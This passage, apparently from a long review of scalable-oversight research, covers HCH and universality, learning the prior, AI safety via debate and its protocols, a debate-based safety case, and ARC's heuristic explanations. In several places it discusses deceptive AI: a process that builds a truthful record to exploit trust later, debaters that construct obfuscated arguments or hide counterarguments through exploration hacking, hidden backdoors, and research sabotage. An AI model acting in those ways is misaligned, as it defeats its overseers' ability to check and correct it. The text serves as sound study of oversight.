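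This assumes that f has reasons that HCH can learn. If f found g by trying many designs and keeping the best, then g is also a product of search, and HCH again has the problem of finding a bridge. The argument also assumes that whatever made HCH universal from the observer's perspective still works from the enlarged one. Christiano thinks this is likely unless the original method depended closely on details of her perspective. He was tentatively optimistic about this case and much more worried about methods that work for no reason anyone can see.

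### The Ramanujan challenge

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan might seem to be a human example of such a method. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. He credited his insights to his family goddess.

In one story, a friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of a certain house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he had known the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to him. For the friend's range, the street has 288 houses and the house is number 204. Anyone can check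 this by confirming that the numbers on each side add up to 20,706.

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu noted that if HCH is ascription universal, it should dominate an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepted that people who break a problem into explicit steps can verify such a prover's results, but saw no reason to think that they could reproduce the intuitions behind them. One commenter thought that Ramanujan's thinking was not wholly unlike that of other brilliant mathematicians, but this doesn't show that explicit steps could replace the thinking of any of them.

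Christiano answered that HCH doesn't have to reproduce the intuitions and may use one "because it works". HCH can check how often the theorem prover's past claims turned out to be true and trust its next one accordingly. HCH has to do more only if the same intuitions also point to other facts that nobody can check against the record.

Even then, HCH may be able to extend its trust. It would compare two hypotheses about the process:

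- The process outputs true statements.
- The process outputs true statements only in cases that people can check.

Both hypotheses predict the same record, so checking more theorems never changes their relative odds. If HCH initially assigns the first hypothesis three times the probability of the second, it will still do so after a million verified theorems. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the first having a higher prior probability.

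Dai objected that the second hypothesis might end up with a probability of almost 50 per cent, which seems unsafe, especially in a scheme that relies on such judgments many times. Even if the chance of error in each round is only 1 per cent and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one error over 20 rounds is 18 per cent. Christiano questioned where the 50 per cent came from. He added that a process reliable only where people check it is probably not catastrophic unless it is also trying to push the system off course.

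In the case that worries Christiano most, the process has aims of its own and outputs true statements to earn trust that it will later exploit. Its record is the same as an honest process's, and its output doesn't reveal its plans. HCH has to find those plans inside the process, which again requires a bridging hypothesis. He said that this part of the definition was still very unclear and called it one of the big research questions.

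### Learning the prior

Christiano later tried to turn the Bayesian argument into a training method, which he called *learning the prior* and others call *imitative generalisation*. It is an alternative to training a network on old cases and hoping that it handles new ones as people would want.

Suppose people train a network to identify dog breeds in photographs, and every husky in the training set is standing on snow. The network could learn that huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs, or it could learn to label any picture with a lot of white in the lower half as a husky. Both rules fit the training set, but only the first works for a husky on grass. People who know about dogs would choose the first because they find it far more plausible.

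The method uses this judgment by searching for a guide z, such as a set of written instructions, that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Prior(z) is how plausible people find the guide before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to label y for picture x if they assumed the guide was true. The sum is over the training set. If both rules predict the labels equally well, the sums are equal and the rule with the higher prior scores higher. Someone who finds the wolf-like-dog rule a million times as plausible as the other rule gives it a score 13.8 points higher, using natural logarithms.

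Since nobody could score millions of guides and pictures by hand, developers train networks to imitate people's judgments. People then use the best-scoring guide to label a random sample of the new pictures, and another network learns from those labels to label the rest. The networks only have to imitate people on cases like the ones they trained on, and people's beliefs determine how what was learned from the old data applies to the new. In Christiano's deduction case, HCH had to work out how well the axioms fit the data. Here the training process works out the fit, and no one has to think about more than one picture at a time.

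This doesn't remove every risk. Suppose a network trains on N examples and then answers 10N questions, and its policy is to give a disastrous answer with a probability of 1 in 10N each time. It has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no disastrous answers in training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano accepted that the method secures only good average behaviour, and that developers would need something like adversarial training for rare failures.

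The main difficulty is deciding what z should be. It has to contain everything a network could learn from the data, and people have to be able to use it and judge how plausible it is. Written instructions may be enough for identifying dog breeds, but it is hard to imagine a text that would let a person predict how proteins fold. People could use debate or amplification to consult a text too long for anyone to read, but the text would still have to exist in a form developers could search for.

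*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes how Christiano and Irving came to expect that z would have to resemble the weights of a network. People might then work with a network whose parts carry written labels, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". But wrong labels can fit the data as well as right ones. If every husky in the training data stands on snow, a snow detector labelled "husky detector" passes every test in training, and people can reject the label only by judging it implausible. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the method may then reduce to *microscope AI*, in which people study a trained network with interpretability tools and use what they learn instead of running it. The AI researcher Beth Barnes, who worked on the method with Christiano, said they had no version in mind that seemed like it would work.

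Christiano and colleagues describe how the method could fail even if all the engineering succeeded. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond, and the method searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the system's camera footage. The best picture might not include diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict every frame and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there. They would also need a way to translate the new picture back into their own concepts.

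Ordinary science may need an unreasonable amount of computing power to explain what a model can predict. A network that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computing power to train than one that can explain why they fold that way. An overseer with only slightly more computing power than the predictor would then lack the explanation.

### Whether models converge on human concepts

Bridging would be easier if capable models tended to organise the world in the same way, particularly if people organised it that way too. Researchers could then reuse much of what they learned about one model when they studied the next. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks grow and improve, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

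Gröger and colleagues tested the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have not become more alike. They used shuffled data to estimate how high the scores would be by chance, and corrected for this. Most of the trend towards greater similarity then disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of representations, but it remained on measures of which items each model places closest together. Larger models might increasingly agree, for example, that a husky's nearest neighbour is a malamute, but not on how far apart the two are.

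Agreement about neighbours helps a little with bridging, because it could help someone match items in one model with items in another, much as known constraints helped to identify a row of the matrix. But matching two networks doesn't translate either of them into human terms.

Other results suggest that the agreement may be shallower than the hypothesis implies. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the middle layers of several language models. On one measure, sharing a type of architecture predicted two models' similarity better than sharing a developer or having training data from the same place. However, this is one of the measures whose trend largely disappeared after Gröger and colleagues' correction, and a measure based on neighbours was inconclusive. The paper also tested whether models represent synonyms similarly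 when the wording disguises the connection, which is harder than recognising a shared topic. Only one of the four models showed a robust effect.

There is less evidence about human brains. Based on the hypothesis, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that handle both pictures and text should match brain recordings more closely. But *The Platonic Brain* (2026) argues that researchers should first find out whether separately trained models of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, become more alike as they improve. It treats this as an open question. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict how actions change a situation. These models are the closest present systems to Christiano's modelling case.

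Even strong convergence would not settle whether overseers can understand a model that has learned something people have not, which is when they most need help. Present models learn mostly from text and pictures that people made, so they may agree because they share this material. Christiano and colleagues thought that models might become less comprehensible as they reached and passed human abilities, and none of these results rules that out.

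Some researchers have tried having the model itself explain its concepts in terms people understand. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a model learns a new word from examples and then describes in plain language what the word means. After learning a word for incorrect answers, the language model Gemma described them as showing no understanding of the question, or as incomplete and incoherent. These descriptions are readable but don't quite define incorrect answers, since a wrong answer can be complete and fluent. People could test such a description by using it to sort new examples, as they would test a guide in learning the prior, but only on examples that someone can already label correctly.

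## Whether debate can bring out the reasons for an answer

When a single model explains its own answer, nobody is there to point out what it omits. Debate adds a second system that is rewarded for pointing out omissions. If the second system is good enough, a judge could learn of a decisive reason that the first had an incentive to hide.

### What optimal play would achieve

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates how debate could bring out the reasons for an answer, using the question of where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about beaches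 or summer temperatures, but if either had settled the question, the debater it favoured would have raised it.

The full reason for the answer is a tree of every possible point and reply, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters always make their best move, that path has the same winner as the whole tree. This depends on the paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his co-authors say that only experiments can show where the claim holds.

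They make the hope more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The human judge becomes a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one debater hands it a solution to check, it can settle those in NP. Each further reply extends its reach, and with polynomially many replies, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The first debater wins on question q if

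∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, if it has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, it has a further statement, and so on until H decides in its favour.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million, 41,538 of them below 500,000. Suppose a debater claims a total of 78,500 but gives the correct count for the lower half. That implies 36,962 primes in the upper half, two more than there are. The opponent challenges the upper half, and the first debater has to split it in two and give a count for each part. They repeat this until, after about 20 rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number.

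But the opponent must be able to count the primes itself to know which half contains the error. Counting them is easy below a million but infeasible for numbers with 2,000 binary digits. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's work even further, measured by the number of bits the judge has to read. For a circuit of s logic gates, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 for a million gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate, the other points to a gate whose value is wrong, and the judge checks that gate. The debaters are again assumed to be all-powerful. A judge who trusts this procedure can be confident of the answer and still have almost no idea why it is right,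 since 23 bits cannot convey the reasons behind a million-gate computation.

None of these results shows that training would produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the PSPACE result that people could supervise models that solve such problems, and argues that the theory should focus on learning.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

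In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, by changing the rules, but they had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

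One illustration uses RSA-2048, a number whose prime factors nobody is known to have found. An honest debater can show that it has factors by running a test that detects composite numbers without factoring them. The dishonest debater splits the possible prime factors at some number X and argues that there are none below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent that could identify the false claim at this split and each later one could factor RSA-2048.

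Suppose an argument of 10,000 steps reaches the false conclusion that a bridge design is safe, and exactly one step is wrong. The honest debater has learned from many other designs that this one will fail, but that doesn't help it find the bad step, so it picks steps at random for the judge to check. Before any checks, the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one flaw.

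| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw | Judge's probability of a flaw if every checked step is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 49.7% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47.4% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 9,000 | 90% | 9.1% |

If a single wrong step among 10,000 could make the conclusion false, the judge learns almost nothing from 100 random checks, which would find that step only 1 per cent of the time. Halving the argument each round, as in the prime-counting debate, doesn't help either, because a debater that has to guess which half contains the wrong step would reach it only about once in 10,000 debates. Random checks work well only if the argument is robust. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 2,000 of the 10,000 steps were wrong, 20 random checks would find a wrong step about 99 per cent of the time.

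A dishonest debater can defend a wrong answer without knowing where the flaw in its argument is. Barnes and Christiano describe a method in which the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, some of these sub-claims will be false, and together the sub-claims make the answer easy to defend. Questioning the debater can't reveal which ones are false, because it doesn't know.

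If the judge rejected every long argument in which a single error would be fatal, many honest arguments would be rejected too. In the physics debates, honest argument trees had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final step to favour the honest side. A dishonest opponent can also claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge hears one side defend it and the other dispute it, and nearly every step anyone checks is correct.

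Obfuscated arguments make it harder to learn a model's reasons, as well as to get right answers. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert is often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's reasoning is short because it relies on concepts that the expert may trust from experience. An honest debater in this position must replace its actual grounds with a much longer argument in simpler terms, and the judge may be unable to tell this argument from an obfuscated one. Even if the honest debater wins, the judge has learned an argument for the answer, but the model may have reached the answer in a different way.

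They had hoped that debaters could show that such reasoning could be trusted by explaining only small parts of it. They now think that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust essentially only what it could verify. For everything else, they look to methods such as learning the prior, which aim to make a model's learned concepts trustworthy directly.

### Writing out every step

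Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, drop the assumption of unlimited power for the honest side. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The first debater carries out the whole computation and writes down every step, in a form that a person could check.
2. The second debater reads it and points to a step it considers wrong, or accepts it.
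3. The judge checks only that step.

The debaters can also question separate copies of each other, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because the second debater has enough compute to read all T steps and can therefore find any error.

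People don't always agree, so the paper also covers judgments that vary at random. In its example, a model acting as a debater reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one as clearly flawed and estimates that 75 per cent of raters would agree. If the other debater objects, human raters judge the exclusion, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent. This version requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if every judgment's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The judge needs a number of ratings proportional to K². If the answer depends fully on every step, K can be as large as T, and debate then saves the judge no work.

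The larger limitation is that the first debater has to write a transcript of the full argument in steps that people can judge, and such an argument may not exist at any feasible length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the human-judgeable form can be too long to produce even when the form that an AI system could judge is short. The expert whose knowledge comes from experience faces the same difficulty again. Doubly-efficient debate makes an explanation easy to check once a model has one that people can follow, but it doesn't help find one.

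### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to debates that follow one path through a large argument. They give the two sides different jobs. A *prover* breaks the question into sub-claims, and an *estimator* only has to say how likely each is to be true:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
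2. The prover splits the question into q sub-claims and says whether the estimator's last probability was too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out which answer it implies. The prover gains the gap between this answer (1 or 0) and the estimator's last probability if it called the direction correctly, and loses the gap if it got the direction wrong.
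5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues on that alone.
6. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim, and this judgment takes the place of the random draw.

The prover gains whatever the estimator loses, but obfuscation no longer helps the prover. Suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, so the estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The honest side therefore only has to give probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about where the flaw is, whereas earlier protocols required it to locate the flaw.

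The theorem has two parts. Let ρ be a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors in its sub-claims. If an honest prover can answer every sub-claim and its argument has sensitivity at most ρ, then against any estimator its expected payoff is, on nearly all questions, at least

1 / ρ^(d+1).

For every prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

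P(the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. Take ρ = 4 and d = 3. An honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039, while a prover that is right 70 per cent of the time earns at most 0.0027 plus η. Training should therefore favour the honest one, provided that η is well below 0.001.

The bound on the size of the estimator's circuit grows in proportion to q·2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of sub-claims per round. Going from four sub-claims to ten multiplies the bound by more than 600,000, although the paper describes the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and obtaining those answers would take exponential computing power. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but training would have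 to find it.

The guarantee holds on average over questions, so it doesn't ensure that the judge reaches the right verdict in each debate. An early preprint had an error in its main theorem because its definition of sensitivity used the wrong kind of probability. The July 2026 version corrects this.

### How sensitive an argument may be

The definition of sensitivity is as follows. Let z be the true answers to the sub-claims and let z′ be a randomly altered copy in which each answer has at most a probability ε of being changed. The argument is *ρ-stable* if

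P(z′ gives a different conclusion from z) ≤ ρ · ε

for every ε and every such way of altering the answers. Changes to different answers may be coordinated, so someone who wants to overturn the conclusion can choose the most damaging combinations.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found that this is equivalent to the known quantity *fractional block sensitivity*, and used it to design a simpler protocol. A defender splits the claim into sub-claims and labels each true or false. A critic can win at once by showing that the argument is more sensitive than ρ. Otherwise, the critic samples a sub-claim, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. After d levels, a person checks the last claim. If the defender's original answer is wrong, the critic catches it with probability at least ρ^(−d). This guarantee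 holds for each individual question, and the critic doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the claim about each paper depends on 99 further items of the same kind, three levels deep. How sensitive the original claim's truth is to individual items depends on how large the majority is.

| What the claim rests on | ρ | Debates per expected catch (ρ³) |
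|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 in support, majority needed | 2.2 | 11 |
| 66 of 99 in support, majority needed | 3.9 | 59 |
| 55 of 99 in support, majority needed | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 of 99 in support, majority needed | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 needed | 99 | 970,299 |

The last row is no better than checking every item, and Li and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in their setting. If the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at each level, any protocol needs a number of human judgments proportional to ρ^d, even with an honest critic to help. The proof assumes that human judgment can only be queried. Classical interactive proofs do better by using the judge's code, which nobody has for human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single prover and no opponent, but according to Li and colleagues these too require either a computation that tolerates errors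 in a small fraction of the judgments or judgments with a special algebraic structure.

Nobody seems to have measured how many real arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect small values of ρ where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. A mathematical proof is at the other extreme, because one false step invalidates it. They suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

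That would leave many claims that are neither formal nor robust. "This essay copies no book in the library" is false if a single book out of a million matches, so splitting it book by book gives a ρ of a million. "This computer design has no backdoor" has the same form, as do the physics arguments that defeated the human debaters. Claims that nothing is wrong seem especially likely to be unstable, and overseers most need to check those claims. Some of them may have a cleverer split, and the prover needs only one split that works for each claim.

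Instability makes prover-estimator debate less useful but not unsafe, because the prover gets little reward for a correct answer that it can't support with a stable argument, even if its grounds for the answer are good. Dai's proposal to reject whatever the overseer can't follow involves the same tradeoff.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a somewhat superhuman AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data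 centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters that play these strategies make mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

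The second claim needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this. It also needs human judgments that are reliable on the questions people see.

The first claim is vulnerable to *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy in training so that training never reinforces it. A debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. If both debaters are copies of one model, neither may ever raise it, and the debate will look ordinary to the judge. The optimal-play argument depends on debaters using any reason that helps them win, which they may not do if they are exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to train the estimator further while holding the prover fixed, and see whether the prover's reward falls. They strongly expect that a solution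 will need new techniques for looking inside models. If they are right, debate could not replace such techniques.

They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis, though they think progress is possible.

### Experiments with judges

Recent experiments test whether debate helps a weak judge enough to be useful in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares three ways for a weaker model to label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. In the first, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. In the second, it hears from a *consultant*, a single model that argues for the answer. In the third, it also sees a critic's position or argument. The paper concludes that debate helps. It also describes experiments from 2025 on four oversight games: Mafia, debate, finding backdoors in code, and wargames. For a fixed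 gap in playing strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw, debate had the highest success rate, but success in every game fell as the overseen system grew stronger. If that trend continues, debate will help least with the strongest systems, which are the ones people most need help overseeing.

In the original 2018 experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Alone, it was 59.4 per cent accurate with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. When two debaters who could see the whole image chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's value.

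Experiments from 2023 and 2024 switched to arguments in words. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human and language-model judges in these experiments were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges made many of their errors with a consultant because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This supports part of the original hope for debate, since an opponent has a motive to show the judge that evidence.

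Debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the gains had not carried over to settings with little or no such gap. An overseer who doesn't know which book an essay copies lacks information, so debate may suit that case. Debate had helped less when judges could see everything but could not follow the reasoning. The 2026 experiment on labelling is more encouraging for such cases, since its judge sees the whole problem.

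A judge may also respond to how debaters present the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses debate turns in which a language model must follow a separate style plan without changing the evidence, claim or conclusion. This design can separate the effect of wording from that of facts. Every protocol above assumes in some form that human judgments on the last sub-claim are reliable. The paper's conclusion that cognitive biases compromise debate threatens that assumption.

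According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The closest example may be DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs. Li and colleagues describe its training as debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

High accuracy would be weak evidence that judges know a model's reasons. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 essays are copied. A judge who passes every essay is right 95 per cent of the time but detects no copying. Researchers would therefore have to report accuracy separately for cases in which the model has information that counts against its own output. Even a judge who correctly rejects a copied essay may do so because the opponent found a weak argument in it, without learning that it was copied from a book.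 To test whether judges know the reasons, researchers could train a model to copy from a book they have chosen, hold debates about its essays, and ask the judges afterwards where the paragraphs came from.

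## Whether every computation that works has a reason that can be found

Debate can reveal a model's reasons only if those reasons exist and someone can find them. Ascription universality also depends on this, because an overseer usually has to work out why a rule succeeds before it can match the knowledge built into the rule. Adam Shimi pointed out that this relies on the conjecture that every heuristic that works well has a simple enough explanation. He believed the conjecture but wanted readers to notice the assumption.

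The conjecture could fail in two ways. A computation might work for no reason at all, or finding its reason might take far more effort than creating the computation did. In the first case, an overseer could still run the computation and rely on its track record, as Christiano suggested for Ramanujan's intuitions, but could not predict when it would stop working. The second case is worse for oversight, because the computation could be using information that the overseer needs but lacks the resources to extract.

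### Programs built to resist explanation

Cryptography has examples of the second kind. An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is hard to understand. With *indistinguishability obfuscation*, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Most cryptographers believe this is possible for any program, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center.

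Suppose two essay-writing programs of the same size produce identical text, but only one takes its best passages from a stored copy of an obscure book. If both were obfuscated, an overseer could study every line of either program and still not know whether it uses the book. An overseer with only modest extra power therefore cannot learn everything about how an arbitrary finished program works. Universality over all such programs looks impossible, unless "reasonable" excludes whatever the obfuscation hides. Other results in cryptography show that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can hide behaviour that no feasible inspection will detect.

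Ordinary trained networks may be easier to understand, because nobody has deliberately scrambled them. Even so, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes analysing the finished weights as hopeless in the worst case. It plans instead to watch the training run and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. ARC hopes that a network too hard to decipher afterwards can still be followed during training, but nobody has proved this. The method also requires access from the start of training, so a company that only refines an old base model might have to train a new one.

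### What a heuristic explanation is

Christiano founded ARC, whose programme grew out of *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, his 2022 paper with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. Filan (2023), in a podcast interview with Xu, describes its aim as formalising heuristic mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians use such reasoning all the time to decide what is probably true, but unlike proofs, it has never had a formal language.

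A *heuristic explanation* is an argument, written in such a language, that a program can use to estimate a quantity. Further arguments can change this estimate, whereas a valid proof gives a certainty that no later discovery can change.

The central rule, the *presumption of independence*, is to treat two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians use it to estimate the number of twin prime pairs below a million. Near a number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Summing this over n up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

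But n and n + 2 are connected. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter, because two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, while n and n + 2 both avoid it only a third of the time. Making the same correction for every larger prime brings the overall factor to 1.32 and the estimate to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169. By the same reasoning, there should be infinitely many twin primes, but nobody has proved this.

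ARC wants to treat a neural network this way. It would start the estimate by assuming that parts of the network are unrelated, and the explanation would list the connections that matter.

### Counting surprise

ARC proposes *surprise accounting* as a way to decide whether an explanation is good enough. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a surprise of 10 bits. Better explanations have a lower total surprise. The total is the surprise of the facts the explanation points out, plus the surprise that remains in the behaviour once you accept those facts.

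Suppose a circuit takes ten bits and returns 1 for all 1,024 possible inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this result would have a surprise of 1,024 bits. Now someone notices that the last gate returns 1 if either of its two inputs is 1, and that the second input is always the opposite of the first, so the circuit must always return 1. If the second input could equally well have been any of 128 signals in the circuit, the fact that it is the opposite of the first has a surprise of 7 bits.

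| Explanation | Surprise of the facts it points out | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| A list of all the outputs | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| The last gate's inputs are opposites | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The list of outputs describes the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. Surprise accounting detects this without relying on a person to judge whether the explanation is illuminating. However, it needs a starting estimate of what would happen by chance, which is hard to define for a large trained network.

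### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

A *heuristic estimator* is a program that turns arguments into estimates. G(Y | π) is its estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments π. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues asked what conditions a heuristic estimator should satisfy. Their guiding principle is that it should not be able to predict its own errors.

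The first condition is *iterated estimation*. If π′ contains only some of the arguments in π, then

G(G(Y | π) | π′) = G(Y | π′).

On average, further arguments should neither raise nor lower the estimator's estimate. Take a circuit that returns 1 only if x₁, x₂, x₃ and a fourth signal w are all 1. If all four are unrelated coin tosses, the circuit returns 1 with probability 1/16. An argument might then show that w is a copy of x₂, which raises the estimate to 1/8, or that w is the opposite of x₂, which lowers it to 0. If these are equally likely, the average of the two new estimates is 1/16, the same as the original estimate.

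The second condition, *error orthogonality*, is stronger:

G((Y − G(Y | π)) · G(Z | π) | π′) = 0.

The error in the estimate of Y must be unrelated to the estimate of any other quantity Z. If estimates of Y tended to be too low whenever the estimate of Z was high, the estimator could have used this pattern to improve its estimates of Y.

The dominance equation has nearly the same form. It can be rewritten as

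𝔼[(X − 𝔼¹[X]) · 1(Φ)] = 0,

where 1(Φ) is 1 if Φ is true and 0 if not. The estimator with few arguments takes the place of the observer 𝔼, and the estimator with more arguments takes the place of the overseer 𝔼¹. Like the observer, a heuristic estimator is meant to be uncertain about mathematics.

The important difference between error orthogonality and dominance is what may multiply the error. In error orthogonality, the multiplier is another estimate by the same program, while in dominance, Φ can also describe the estimates of a rival, 𝔼². An estimator with almost no arguments could satisfy both of the 2024 conditions and contain nothing that a network has learned. The conditions make an estimator use its arguments consistently, but to match a model, it would also need arguments that contain what the model has learned.

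The 2024 paper reports that it is hard even to tell whether a given estimator satisfies these conditions. It also examines a more testable condition, *accuracy*, which roughly requires an estimator's errors to average zero over a class of problems. For two estimation problems, it describes obstacles to building an estimator that is accurate in this sense.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

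An estimator is useful only if there are arguments to give it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, people would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. In 2025 Neyman published a formal version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

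The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a verifier V, running in polynomial time, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

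- for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Property P is meant to be the outrageous coincidence. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 cases. The probability of none at all is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. In general it is roughly

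(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

Some circuits have property P because they aren't random. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones. According to the conjecture, any circuit with property P has some structure of this sort, which a short string can identify.

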